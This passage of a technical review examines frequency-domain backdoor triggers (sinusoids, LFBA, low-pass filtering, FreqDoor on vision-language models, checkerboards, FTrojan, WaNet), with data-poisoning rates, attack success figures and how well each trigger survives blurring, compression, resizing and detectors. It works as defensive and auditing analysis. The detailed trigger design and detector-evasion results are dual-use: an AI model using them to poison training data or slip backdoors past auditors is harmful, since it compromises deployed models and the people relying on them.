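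The traffic signs were harder to attack. Barni and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class, or a little over 1% of the training set, with a sinusoid of amplitude 20. From the weakest to the strongest of four test signals, the ASR for four target signs rose from 73% to 83%, 39% to 87%, 52% to 93% and 26% to 78%. These figures average only the seven of the 15 other classes on which the attack worked best, so the rate over all 15 must have been lower. Poisoning a larger share of the target class did not help much. The researchers describe the sinusoid at amplitude 20 as almost but not perfectly invisible, and the attack often needed a considerably stronger one at test time.

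They also trained one traffic-sign network with two triggers, six cycles for one target and three cycles for another. Averaged again over the seven best classes, the success rates were 80% and 56% at a test amplitude of 40, and 90% and 67% at 60. The network had therefore learned to distinguish the two frequencies, which a general sensitivity to faint stripes would not explain.

### Optimising a trigger and filtering every update

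A sinusoid is simple to write down, but a given network may not learn it easily. Zeng and colleagues looked for smooth patterns that a network does learn easily. Ideally, the attacker would choose the trigger *r* that works best on a network already trained with that trigger:

$$\min_{r}\ \sum_i L\big(f_{\theta(r)}(\tilde{x}_i),\,t\big)$$

where *t* is the target class and θ(*r*) stands for the weights that result from training on data poisoned with *r*. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the network for every candidate. Zeng and colleagues instead used a clean, fully trained network as a guide. Their search starts from a blank pattern and repeatedly asks which change to the pixels would move images towards the target class. A low-pass filter removes the fine detail from each such change before the algorithm adds it to the trigger. The algorithm also revises the target as it goes,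 choosing the class into which most of the misclassified images fall.

The timing of the filter matters because changes computed from a network's gradients contain sharp local spikes. When the pattern was checked against a smoothness limit only after it was computed, the spikes soon exceeded the limit. If every update is filtered, the search continues from a smooth pattern, and later updates can compensate for what the filter removed.

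Zeng and colleagues tested the optimised trigger on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The trigger reached an ASR of 97.25%, with clean accuracy of 84.54%, compared with 85.50% for the network without a backdoor. For comparison, they passed random patches and natural images through the low-pass filter and used the filtered images as triggers. Five of these triggers gave an average ASR of 75.54% and reduced clean accuracy to 76.29%. On traffic signs, the optimised trigger reached an ASR of 97.86% with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

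Blurring an existing trigger falls short partly because it discards most of the signal. In the calculated example above, the blurred white square keeps less than a quarter of its original energy, and its peak brightness drops to about 45% of its original value. The attacker could amplify what is left, but a broad pale blotch resembles the ordinary shading of a photograph. The loss of nine percentage points in clean accuracy is consistent with a network that confuses the blotch with genuine content, but the experiment does not separate the effect of this confusion from that of the lost signal.

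The optimised trigger already misleads a clean network during the search, so the poisoned training only has to strengthen an existing weakness. The ASR reached about 95% within one pass through the training data, while accuracy on the training images was still below 30%. Part of the final 97.25% ASR may therefore come from a weakness the network would have had without poisoning. An auditor who finds such a pattern cannot conclude from its effect alone that somebody planted it. Comparing the suspect model with an independently trained clean one would help to distinguish a planted trigger from a natural weakness.

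### A search without access to the model

The search by Zeng and colleagues needs the gradients of a trained network similar to the one under attack. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who only supplies data and never sees the victim's model or its training. Its method, LFBA, adds small amounts to three coefficients of an image's cosine transform, which is the same as overlaying three faint cosine waves. The attacker chooses the coefficients and amounts by testing candidate triggers. For each candidate, the attacker briefly trains a stand-in model on poisoned data and scores the trigger by how well it works, minus a penalty for how much it changes the image.

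The researchers restricted the search to a low-frequency corner containing about 18.3% of the coefficients. If that corner is square, it extends to just under seven cycles across a 32-pixel image, so it would include waves like the six-cycle sinusoid. They call the search simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum, but the algorithm they give draws each candidate at random and keeps only improvements. Good low-frequency triggers are apparently common enough for a random search to find them.

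With 5% of the training data poisoned and the labels changed, LFBA reached an ASR between 99.72% and 99.97% on five datasets of digits, objects, traffic signs and faces. The plain sinusoid did equally well in the same comparison, with 99.98% on CIFAR-10. What the search achieved was a much fainter trigger. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{d}$$

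where *d* is the root-mean-square change per pixel, so a higher value means a smaller change. On CIFAR-10, the PSNR was 25.3 dB for the sinusoid and 44.3 dB for LFBA. These correspond to typical changes of about 14 and 1.6 brightness levels.

Qiao and colleagues then processed the test images with common filters and JPEG compression. They compared LFBA with three other triggers: one found by running the same search over the whole spectrum, a *BadNets* patch, and FTrojan, an earlier attack that changes fixed middle and high frequencies. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10. Wiener filters and BM3D are denoising methods that adapt to image content.

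| Processing | LFBA, low frequencies | Same search, whole spectrum | FTrojan | *BadNets* patch | Clean accuracy of the LFBA model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Gaussian blur, 3×3 | 98.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 15.1% | 72.2% |
| Gaussian blur, 5×5 | 97.3% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 6.9% | 53.5% |
| Wiener filter, 5×5 | 95.7% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 90.8% | 52.0% |
| BM3D, stronger setting | 98.0% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 94.1% | 86.7% |
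| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.8% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 97.9% | 82.7% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 75.9% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 92.6% | 76.2% |

The whole-spectrum search is the most informative control, because it differs from LFBA only in the frequencies available to it. Both triggers worked almost perfectly on unprocessed images, but only the low-frequency one survived blurring, because a blur weakens high frequencies more than low ones. A 3×3 blur with the common weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ in each direction multiplies the amplitude of a horizontal wave by cos²(π*f*/*N*), where *f* is the number of cycles across a row of *N* pixels. On a 32-pixel row, a wave of six cycles keeps 69% of its amplitude and one of 14 cycles keeps 4%.

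JPEG compression affected LFBA more than blurring did, and the patch survived JPEG better than LFBA did, probably because LFBA's trigger is faint. A uniform shift of 1.6 levels changes the first coefficient of an 8×8 JPEG block by about 13, and at quality 50 the standard brightness table rounds that coefficient to multiples of 16. Rounding can therefore erase such a small change even at the lowest frequency, whereas a high-contrast patch far exceeds the rounding step.

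The last column shows how the filters affect clean accuracy on images this small. A 3×3 blur reduced clean accuracy by about 20 percentage points and had almost no effect on LFBA. On a larger image, a blur of the same width in pixels would do less harm, but it would also remove less of a trigger with the same number of cycles. Qiao and colleagues chose the filter settings themselves, and most of their experiments used images of at most a few tens of pixels a side. According to its abstract, the conference version (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025, same title) also includes tests on vision transformers.

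The trigger can also be too faint for the model to learn. On traffic signs, the change to each coefficient was limited to 0.5. Lowering the limit to 0.1 gave an ASR of 77% with one altered coefficient and 92.8% with four, and at 0.01 the ASR fell below 20%. With a limit of 1, altering a single coefficient was enough for nearly 100%, but it left a more noticeable trace in the spectrum.

### Triggers made by removing detail

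FTrojan's results show that designing a trigger in the frequency domain does not make it a low-frequency trigger. The word "domain" describes how the attacker constructs the pattern, and the pattern's energy can lie anywhere. An attack from 2023 is easier to misread, because its name suggests smoothness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, add nothing to the image. They take its Fourier transform, delete every component beyond a chosen radius *r* and transform the rest back:

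$$\tilde{F}(u,v)=\begin{cases}F(u,v) & \text{if } \sqrt{u^2+v^2}\le r\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The "low-pass attack" uses the absence of fine detail as its trigger. Subtracting the original image from the triggered one leaves only high frequencies, with their signs reversed. The attack is therefore the opposite of a smooth trigger as defined here, even though it makes the image smoother. The difference also varies from image to image, because it consists of the fine detail each one contained.

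The attack worked with 1% of the training data poisoned. On CIFAR-10, where the radius *r* can be at most 16, a radius of 12 gave an ASR of 97.10% and a clean accuracy of 87.74%. The ASR was 98.27% on traffic signs with a radius of 13, and 99.62% on 64-pixel faces with a radius of 25. In the same comparison on CIFAR-10, the filtered images had a PSNR of 32.9 dB, against 26.2 dB for the sinusoid.

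Shrinking an image can destroy this trigger, unlike a smooth one. Shrinking a 32-pixel image to 16 pixels with anti-aliasing removes most of the detail that distinguishes a clean image from one filtered at radius 12, so the model has little left to detect.

Blurring could even help the attacker. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on one filter radius also responded to images filtered at nearby radii. A defender who blurs every input might therefore activate the backdoor on clean images, and a photograph enlarged from a small original might activate it by accident. To make the trigger more specific, the researchers added training images filtered at other radii, with correct labels. This largely confined the response to the chosen radius but slightly reduced the ASR. An auditor would have to test whether a Gaussian blur, which fades detail gradually, is similar enough to the sharp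 cut-off to activate such a model.

### *FreqDoor* and vision-language models

The experiments so far used classifiers and small images. Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, moved the idea to three models that answer in text: BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and a version of LLaVA. Their attack mixes the spectra of two pictures. The attacker moves the amplitudes *A*c of the waves in the user's picture part of the way towards the amplitudes *A*s of those in a fixed source picture:

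$$\tilde{A}=A_c+\alpha M\,(A_s-A_c)$$

The mask *M* is 1 at the selected frequencies and 0 elsewhere, and α, normally 0.15, sets the strength. The phase, or position, of each wave does not change. Since the phases carry most of a picture's layout, the scene remains recognisable and no faint copy of the source picture appears in it.

Keeping the phase also makes the trigger depend on the image. At each selected frequency, the change strengthens or weakens a wave already in the image, in proportion to the difference between the two amplitudes. The same source therefore produces a different pixel pattern on every image, so an auditor who subtracts a clean image from its triggered copy recovers the trigger for that image only.

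Prodhan and colleagues assume the attacker is a model supplier or fine-tuning service. They trained only the projector, the small component that passes the image encoder's output to the language model, on data in which 40% of the examples were poisoned. The attack counts as successful when the attacker's text appears within an otherwise normal answer. They tested captioning on Flickr8k and COCO, and question answering on VQAv2 and OK-VQA. In the captioning tests, they also applied JPEG compression and a Gaussian blur.

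| ASR | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 99.6% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Flickr8k after JPEG | 64.0% | 64.0% | 53.2% |
| Flickr8k after blur | 61.5% | 75.9% | 8.5% |
| COCO | 89.3% | 83.6% | 54.5% |
| COCO after JPEG | 55.9% | 59.1% | 51.6% |
| COCO after blur | 57.6% | 75.4% | 9.8% |
| VQAv2 | 99.6% | 92.4% | 79.6% |
| OK-VQA | 98.1% | 85.9% | 89.6% |

The results on LLaVA contrast with *BackdoorVLM*, where a sinusoidal overlay had no effect on LLaVA-1.5 at a poisoning rate of about 1%. The two attacks differ in trigger, target behaviour and model version, but the larger difference is probably the attacker's control over training. An attacker who controls training and poisons 40% of the examples can establish an association that a data supplier could not. Even so, *FreqDoor* was no more effective than simpler triggers. For BLIP-2 captions on COCO, the paper lists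 99.2% for a *BadNets* patch.

Prodhan and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack "remains effective under common image preprocessing". Their results support this for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, where more than half of the triggered images still worked after JPEG compression and after blurring. For LLaVA, the results support it only for JPEG compression. Blurring reduced LLaVA's ASR from 98.4% to 8.5% on Flickr8k and from 54.5% to 9.8% on COCO, which effectively disables the backdoor.

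A trigger confined to low frequencies should have withstood a moderate blur, so it matters which frequencies *FreqDoor* uses. Its formula allows any mask. In a follow-up experiment, Prodhan and colleagues limited the trigger to one frequency band at a time without retraining the models. Low frequencies alone gave an ASR of 50.4% on InstructBLIP, 54.5% on LLaVA and 56.0% on BLIP-2. Middle frequencies gave at most 4.0%, and high frequencies at most 3.2%. They conclude that the backdoor responds mainly to low frequencies.

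Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. First, the low-frequency trigger was much stronger than the middle-frequency one. Their PSNRs were 29.2 dB and 45.6 dB, which means the low band changed the pixels about 6.6 times as much. A comparison at equal strength might have come out differently. Second, the researchers did not retrain the models for each band, so the result shows what these models respond to but not what they could learn. For BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, the low band alone also fell well short of the complete trigger, which reached 89.6% and 84.4% in a companion test at the normal strength. The description of that test includes a separate mixing ratio for frequencies outside the mask, but the published formula has no term for it, so the default trigger may cover more of the spectrum than the formula suggests.

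LLaVA's response to blurring remains puzzling. The low band alone activated its backdoor in 54.5% of cases and the other bands almost never did, yet a blur, which mainly removes high frequencies, nearly eliminated the response. The blur may have been wide enough to weaken the low band too, or LLaVA's encoder may respond to blurred images in a way that masks the trigger. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

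The companion test varied α at test time and reproduced the pattern that Barni and colleagues found with digits. As α rose from 0.05 to 0.25, the ASR rose from 24.4% to 99.2% on BLIP-2, from 31.6% to 94.0% on InstructBLIP and from 20.4% to 55.2% on LLaVA. Raising α further to 0.35 did not increase the ASR. At the normal α of 0.15, the PSNR was about 27.7 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of roughly ten brightness levels. This is closer to the plain sinusoid than to LFBA, and is hard to reconcile with the description of the trigger as visually imperceptible.

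Prodhan and colleagues also ran three existing backdoor detectors, each set to wrongly flag about 5% of clean images. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers among a model's internal features, caught 12.2% of triggered images on BLIP-2, 4.4% on InstructBLIP and 7.6% on LLaVA. "Spectral" here refers to a decomposition of those features, not to spatial frequency, so evading this detector is no evidence that the trigger would pass a frequency inspection.

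Beatrix, which examines correlations between a model's activations, detected 57.6%, 21.6% and 5.0% of triggered images on the same three models. STRIP, which superimposes other pictures on the input and checks whether the output stays unusually stable, detected 60.0% on BLIP-2 and 50.6% on InstructBLIP. Its result on LLaVA is unusable because, at the chosen threshold, it flagged 53.1% of clean images and only 34.4% of triggered ones.

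The paper reports that Beatrix has an AUROC of 0.990 on BLIP-2 and catches 57.6% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random triggered image above a random clean one. With that detection rate, it can be at most 0.05 × 0.576 + 0.95 = 0.979, so the two figures cannot come from the same set of scores and need correcting before anyone relies on them. By either figure, Beatrix had a substantial ability to detect the backdoor in BLIP-2, but it had almost none in LLaVA, where a simple blur was most effective.

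## Checkerboards and other triggers built on a grid

A checkerboard has abrupt edges, but most of its energy lies at a single frequency in each direction. One-pixel cells give the highest frequency an image can hold, while large cells give a frequency low enough to survive resizing, as a smooth trigger does.

Three properties determine how a checkerboard trigger behaves. The **cell size** *b* is the width of each uniform square in pixels, so the pattern repeats every 2*b* pixels. The **contrast** depends on the amplitude *A*, the amount by which light cells raise the brightness and dark cells lower it. The **alignment** is the position of the cell boundaries relative to the groups of pixels that a resizing method combines.

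Mathematically, a checkerboard is the product of two square waves, one running across the image and one running down:

$$v(x,y)=A\,q(x)\,q(y),\qquad q(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\left[\sin\frac{\pi x}{b}+\frac{1}{3}\sin\frac{3\pi x}{b}+\frac{1}{5}\sin\frac{5\pi x}{b}+\dots\right]$$

The first term is a plain wave. The later terms, called harmonics, are waves at odd multiples of its frequency (three times, five times and so on), and they sharpen it into steps. In an ideal checkerboard, the product of the two plain waves carries 66% of the energy, and the harmonics that form the edges carry the rest.

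The size of a checkerboard's cells in pixels limits how many harmonics the pattern can have. With four-pixel cells, it has only one in each direction, and the main component carries 73% of the energy. On an image 32 pixels wide, the main component has four cycles in each direction and the harmonic has 12. Halving the image lowers the Nyquist limit to eight cycles, which is above the main component's frequency but below the harmonic's. Resizing therefore degrades the edges of the cells first. With one- or two-pixel cells, the pattern has only a single frequency in each direction and no harmonics.

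### Halving three checkerboards

The table shows how checkerboards of amplitude 20 change when 2×2 groups of pixels are averaged to halve the image's width and height. The values are calculated, not measured.

| Cell size | Cells aligned with the groups | Shifted one pixel sideways | Shifted one pixel sideways and one down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0 everywhere | 0 everywhere | 0 everywhere |
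| 2 pixels | ±20 everywhere | 0 everywhere | 0 everywhere |
| 4 pixels | ±20 everywhere | ±20 at half of the pixels, 0 elsewhere | ±20 at a quarter of the pixels, 0 elsewhere |

With one-pixel cells, every group contains two light and two dark pixels, which cancel. With two-pixel cells, each group either lies inside one cell or straddles a boundary, so shifting the pattern by one pixel switches it between full contrast and none. The two-pixel pattern is exactly at the Nyquist limit of the smaller image, where the two samples per cycle can land on the wave's peaks or its zero crossings.

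Four-pixel cells survive whether they are aligned or shifted. Along one row, the aligned pattern shrinks to 20, 20, −20, −20 and the shifted one to 20, 0, −20, 0. Both are waves of the same frequency, but the shifted one has only 71% of the amplitude. The difference comes from aliasing, which makes the harmonic at 12 cycles reappear at four, the frequency of the main wave, in the smaller image. There it strengthens the main wave when the cells are aligned and weakens it when they are shifted.

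The same reasoning works for any whole-number ratio *s* between the old width and the new:

- A cell at least 2*s* − 1 pixels wide always contains one complete group, so part of the pattern keeps its full contrast whatever the alignment.
- If the cell is exactly *s* pixels wide, a shift of *d* pixels (up to *s*) multiplies the contrast by |1 − 2*d*/*s*| in each direction.
- Smaller cells never keep their full contrast, and they vanish completely if *s* is a multiple of 2*b*.

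Cell size therefore matters only in relation to the resize ratio. Gemma 4 shrinks the 4000×3000 photo by a factor of about 4.4, to 912×672 pixels. If the resizing averaged the pixels, cells nine pixels wide would be large enough to survive at any alignment, although a person would see them as fine texture in the original.

Few real resizing ratios are whole numbers, so the pixel groups usually drift across the checkerboard's cells. If the cells are about as wide as the ratio, the resized image has alternating areas of strong and faint pattern, and cropping the picture first moves those areas. Nearest-neighbour halving copies one pixel from each group and skips the rest, so it turns a one-pixel checkerboard into a uniform change of 20 levels. An auditor should therefore test a block trigger with the deployed resizing code and at several offsets, because a single test might use the alignment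 at which the pattern disappears.

### An objective that favours the finest cells

Large cells help a checkerboard survive resizing, but small cells can make it much easier for a model to learn. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the best fixed pattern for a clean-label attack. It assumes the attacker is a data supplier who designs the pattern without training a model or looking at any images.

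Their approach treats the trigger as a signal and the natural variation between photographs as noise. Suppose the attacker adds a pattern δ, with values between −1 and 1, at amplitude α. A detector computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights *w*. The trigger shifts this sum by α*w*ᵀδ and leaves its variance, *w*ᵀΣ*w*, unchanged. Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the pixel values vary together across clean images. The Fisher discriminant ratio divides the squared shift by the sum of the two variances, one for clean and one for triggered images. With the best possible weights, which are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, it equals

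$$\max_{w}\frac{\alpha^2(w^{\top}\delta)^2}{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma w}=\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The inverse of Σ gives the most weight to patterns that rarely occur in photographs. Since photographs have little power at high frequencies, the objective favours fine detail, which resizing tends to remove.

The attacker does not know Σ, so Yang and colleagues replace its inverse with a simple assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. They also require the same pattern *g* in the red, green and blue channels. The attacker then maximises

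$$\lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours }i,j}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2$$

where λ and β are positive constants and each pixel's neighbours are the ones above, below, left and right. No squared difference can exceed 4, which requires one neighbour to be 1 and the other −1. A one-pixel checkerboard achieves this for every pair at once, and only its negative does equally well.

The result depends on which pixels count as neighbours. Diagonal neighbours in a checkerboard have equal values, so they add nothing to the pattern's score. Yang and colleagues show that one-pixel stripes score higher if diagonal pairs get more than about half the weight of horizontal and vertical ones. The one-pixel checkerboard is therefore optimal for this model of photographs. Only an experiment can show how well a network learns it.

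### Twenty poisoned images

The main tests used a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, trained on four datasets. CelebA-8 sorts faces into eight classes, and the ImageNet subset has 100 classes. The last column is also a test of amplification, because the attacker makes the trigger 50% stronger at test time only.

| Dataset (image width) | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Amplitude | ASR | ASR at 1.5 times the amplitude |
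|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32) | 20 | 0.4% | 10 | 95.72% | 99.76% |
| CIFAR-100 (32) | 50 | 10% | 10 | 96.39% | 99.48% |
| CelebA-8 (64) | 20 | 0.04% | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset (224) | 520 | 40% | 16 | 83.76% | 98.14% |

Clean accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of a network trained on clean data. Networks without a backdoor assigned images with the checkerboard to the target class at most 5.20% of the time, so poisoning accounts for almost the whole effect. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image gave an attack success rate of 74.41%.

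The attack was harder to carry out on larger images. The 520 poisoned images in the ImageNet subset are 0.4% of the training data but 40% of the target class, and reducing their number to 460 lowered the ASR to 59.23%. Vision transformers also learned the trigger less easily. For a small transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 35.77% with 20 poisoned images and 53.58% with 100.

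With the same 20 images and the same amplitude, the sinusoidal trigger of Barni and colleagues had an ASR of 0.36%. In its published configuration, with 500 poisoned images, it reached 92.5%. A network can therefore learn the smooth trigger, but it needs far more examples or a stronger signal.

Yang and colleagues then compared eight patterns on CIFAR-10, each with 20 poisoned images and an amplitude of 10. Two of the patterns came from a numerical search that used the measured covariance of the 50,000 training images. The middle column gives the calculated share of neighbouring pairs with opposite signs, which determines the score of any pattern made only of 1 and −1.

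| Pattern | Neighbouring pairs with opposite signs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel checkerboard | 100% | 95.72% |
| Searched pattern, same in all colour channels | – | 93.48% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 50% | 84.01% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 50% | 58.44% |
| Checkerboard with 2×2-pixel cells | 48% | 33.93% |
| Searched pattern, colour channels independent | – | 10.23% |
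| Random 1 and −1 | about 50% | 4.15% |
| Random values between −1 and 1 | – | 0.64% |

The one-pixel checkerboard has the highest score and the highest ASR, but the score predicts ASR poorly for the other patterns. Four of them have nearly the same score, yet their ASRs range from 4.15% to 84.01%. Regularity probably explains much of this variation, because a small filter can recognise stripes anywhere in the image, whereas a network has to learn a random pattern position by position. The objective also does not explain the 26-percentage-point gap between vertical and horizontal stripes.

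Alignment may have contributed to the low ASR of the 2×2 version. Training included standard spatial augmentation, which usually shifts each image by a few pixels. A checkerboard with one-pixel cells has two possible alignments, while one with two-pixel cells has eight, so the network would have had more versions of the 2×2 pattern to learn from the same 20 images. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

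### Blur, compression and removal of the pattern

The defence tests included blurring and compression but no resizing. For these tests, Yang and colleagues used more poisoned images for the 2×2 version, 100 instead of 20 on CIFAR-10 and 650 instead of 520 on the ImageNet subset. Each cell in the table gives the one-pixel version first and the 2×2 version second. The contrast figures are calculated from the filter weights, and the success rates are measured at the training amplitude.

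| Processing | Contrast left | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, 3×3, standard deviation 0.5 | 33% / 62% | 96.0% / 43.5% | 80.3% / 60.5% |
| Gaussian blur, 3×3, standard deviation 1 | 1% / 20% | 0.7% / 70.8% | 12.5% / 55.6% |
| Mean filter, 3×3 | 11% / 11% | 65.1% / 23.9% | 50.2% / 55.6% |
| Mean filter, 5×5 | 4% / 4% | 1.2% / 15.3% | 10.5% / 43.6% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | – | 44.8% / 52.8% | 53.7% / 50.1% |
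| JPEG, quality 85 | – | 0.6% / 47.5% | 0.2% / 40.8% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | – | 0.9% / 3.1% | 0.1% / 20.7% |

The stronger Gaussian blur leaves about 20 times as much contrast in the 2×2 version as in the one-pixel version, as expected with larger cells. The 2×2 version kept working under this blur, while the one-pixel version failed. A 3×3 or 5×5 mean filter, however, weakens both versions equally. The 2×2 version's advantage under the 5×5 filter therefore more likely comes from its additional poisoned images than from its lower frequency, which Yang and colleagues credit for its better resistance to aggressive smoothing. Under the 3×3 filter on CIFAR-10, the one-pixel version did better with a fifth as many poisoned images.

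Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 93.08% after the stronger Gaussian blur and 88.41% after the 5×5 mean filter, which is surprisingly high given that Qiao and colleagues' network lost about 20 percentage points to a 3×3 blur. The difference suggests that Yang and colleagues trained their networks on filtered images. If so, their results apply to a defender who filters the training data as well as the inputs. Training on filtered images would also help explain why more blur raised the ASR of the 2×2 version on CIFAR-10, since blurring would remove competing detail from those images.

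The effect of JPEG compression is harder to explain. A one-pixel checkerboard of amplitude 10 changes the highest-frequency brightness coefficient of each 8×8 block by about 66, and at quality 85 the standard table rounds that coefficient to multiples of 30. Most of this component should therefore remain, yet the ASR fell below 1%. The network may depend on details of the pattern that compression alters.

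Yang and colleagues also tested a filter designed for this trigger. It measures how strongly an image correlates with a one-pixel checkerboard and subtracts that amount of the pattern. The ASR fell only to 50.04% on CIFAR-10 and 53.30% on the ImageNet subset, and it recovered to 89.19% and 84.58% when they doubled the trigger's amplitude at test time. These figures are puzzling because adding the trigger raises the measured correlation by exactly its amplitude, so a triggered image and its clean original should be identical after filtering. They should differ only if the trigger pushes some pixels past black or white and clipping distorts the pattern. Either clipping has a large effect or the filter did not match the trigger exactly, so the result is weak evidence that the backdoor can survive removal of its pattern.

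Nineteen existing defences, including methods that reconstruct triggers, also failed to detect or remove the backdoor reliably. FREAK, a detector designed for high-frequency triggers, flagged 49.05% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 13.86% of clean ones.

### *FTrojan* and its blocks

A trigger can use a grid without consisting of large cells. *FTrojan*, the attack that blurring disabled in Qiao and colleagues' comparison, divides the image into blocks and adds fine waves inside each one. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, describe the procedure in five steps:

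1. Convert the image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour.
2. Divide the colour channels into blocks of 32×32 pixels and compute the cosine transform of each block.
3. Change two coefficients by a fixed amount, one at index (15, 15) and one at (31, 31).
4. Reverse the cosine transform.
5. Convert the image back to red, green and blue.

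Each block is 32 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel image is a single block and a 224-pixel image contains 49. The large blocks do not protect the trigger from resizing, because the two indices correspond to waves with 7.5 and 15.5 cycles across a block, whatever the size of the image. Averaging 2×2 groups of pixels would leave 55% of the first wave's amplitude and 0.2% of the second's, and averaging 4×4 groups would leave about 0.5% of the first's.

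The attack reached an ASR between 99.25% and 99.97% on five datasets with 5% of the training data poisoned and the labels changed. On CIFAR-10, the PSNR was 40.9 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 2.3 brightness levels. On 224-pixel ImageNet photographs, altering nine of the 49 blocks was enough for an ASR of 90.63%, while altering four gave only 15.5%.

Wang and colleagues also placed the whole change at one frequency at a time. These results are for 32-pixel images:

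| Coefficient index | Cycles in the two directions | ASR, traffic signs | ASR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 1 and 3 | 81.49% | 84.16% |
| (4, 4) | 2 and 2 | 44.71% | 70.85% |
| (8, 8) | 4 and 4 | 77.11% | 13.72% |
| (8, 20) | 4 and 10 | 94.63% | 96.91% |
| (12, 12) | 6 and 6 | 96.65% | 90.36% |
| (20, 20) | 10 and 10 | 95.21% | 99.71% |
| (28, 28) | 14 and 14 | 98.73% | 99.94% |

Low-frequency triggers had lower and more erratic success rates, and reduced clean accuracy by 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points. This fits the reasoning behind the checkerboard objective, since a change of fixed size stands out less at frequencies where photographs have more power. Models can still learn low-frequency triggers, as LFBA showed, but LFBA searched for which coefficients to change and by how much, while Wang and colleagues changed each position by a fixed amount.

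In a second test, they varied the size of the change from 1 to 50. The attack success rate was high once the change passed a threshold, and they chose a change of 30 for the small images and 50 for the large ones. They judged that changes of up to 100 at middle and high frequencies caused no visible abnormality.

A clean-label version on CIFAR-10 also suggested that fine detail is easier to learn. Using the high-frequency coefficient alone gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.89%, compared with 53.33% for the middle-frequency one, although both versions also relied on adversarial changes that made the original content harder to learn.

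### *WaNet* and its smooth field

Warping also starts from a coarse grid. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) places a 4×4 grid of control points over the image and gives each point a random horizontal and vertical displacement, scaled so that the average size is half a pixel in each direction. Bicubic interpolation between the points then produces a smooth field that assigns a small displacement to every pixel.

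The field is smooth, but the change in the pixels is not. For a small displacement **d**, the change is approximately the displacement multiplied by the local slope of the image:

$$\tilde{x}-x\approx \mathbf{d}\cdot\nabla x$$

Moving the sampling point by half a pixel changes the sampled brightness by 50 levels between neighbouring pixels that differ by 100, but by only a quarter of a level in a sky that varies by half a level per pixel.

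The slope also determines the spectrum of the change. Taking the slope multiplies the power at each frequency *f* by *f*², which cancels the 1/*f*² decline in photographs, so the change made by a small warp has roughly equal power at all frequencies. On a 32-pixel image, only about 5% of its energy would lie below four cycles and 22% below eight, compared with 54% and 77% for the photograph itself. *WaNet* therefore doesn't meet the definition used for smooth triggers, even though its displacement field is very smooth. Resizing should weaken it, and tests of input filtering show by how much.

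Only a model supplier can carry out the attack, because it changes the training procedure as well as the data. Nguyen and Tran warped 10% of the training images with one fixed field and gave them the target label. They warped another 20% with the same field plus random displacements and kept the correct labels. Without this second group, the networks learned pixel-level artefacts of warping instead of the particular warp, which made the backdoor easier to detect with trigger reconstruction.

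The attack success rate (ASR) was between 98.78% and 99.86% on four datasets of digits, objects, traffic signs and faces. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.15%, and accuracy on images with randomly altered warps was 93.55%, so the network had learned to distinguish the chosen warping field from similar ones. People who tried to tell triggered images from clean ones were wrong 28.0% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier triggers.

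Nguyen and Tran also photographed triggered images on a screen and report that the ASR stayed near 100%. This is consistent with the expected weakness under resizing, because a camera can use many pixels to record each pixel of an enlarged 32-pixel image. The fine detail at the image's edges may therefore survive both the photograph and the later reduction to 32 pixels. Shrinking the original below 32 pixels would remove that detail before the network received it.

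## How visibility, learnability and robustness trade off

A backdoor trigger has three requirements: people who look at the images should not notice it, a model should learn it from few examples, and enough of it should remain after resizing or compression. Papers often call a trigger "stealthy" or "effective" without separating these requirements. According to Wang and colleagues, pixel-space triggers that a network recognises tend to be visible to people, and they present the frequency domain as a solution. However, every change to a frequency also changes pixels, so the choice of domain cannot resolve the conflict by itself. The outcome depends on which frequencies carry the trigger and how strong it is.

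### What people notice at different distances

In good light, human contrast sensitivity peaks at middle frequencies, for stripes of about two to five cycles per degree of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees). Wider and narrower stripes need more contrast to be visible, and beyond about 60 cycles per degree most people see an even grey.

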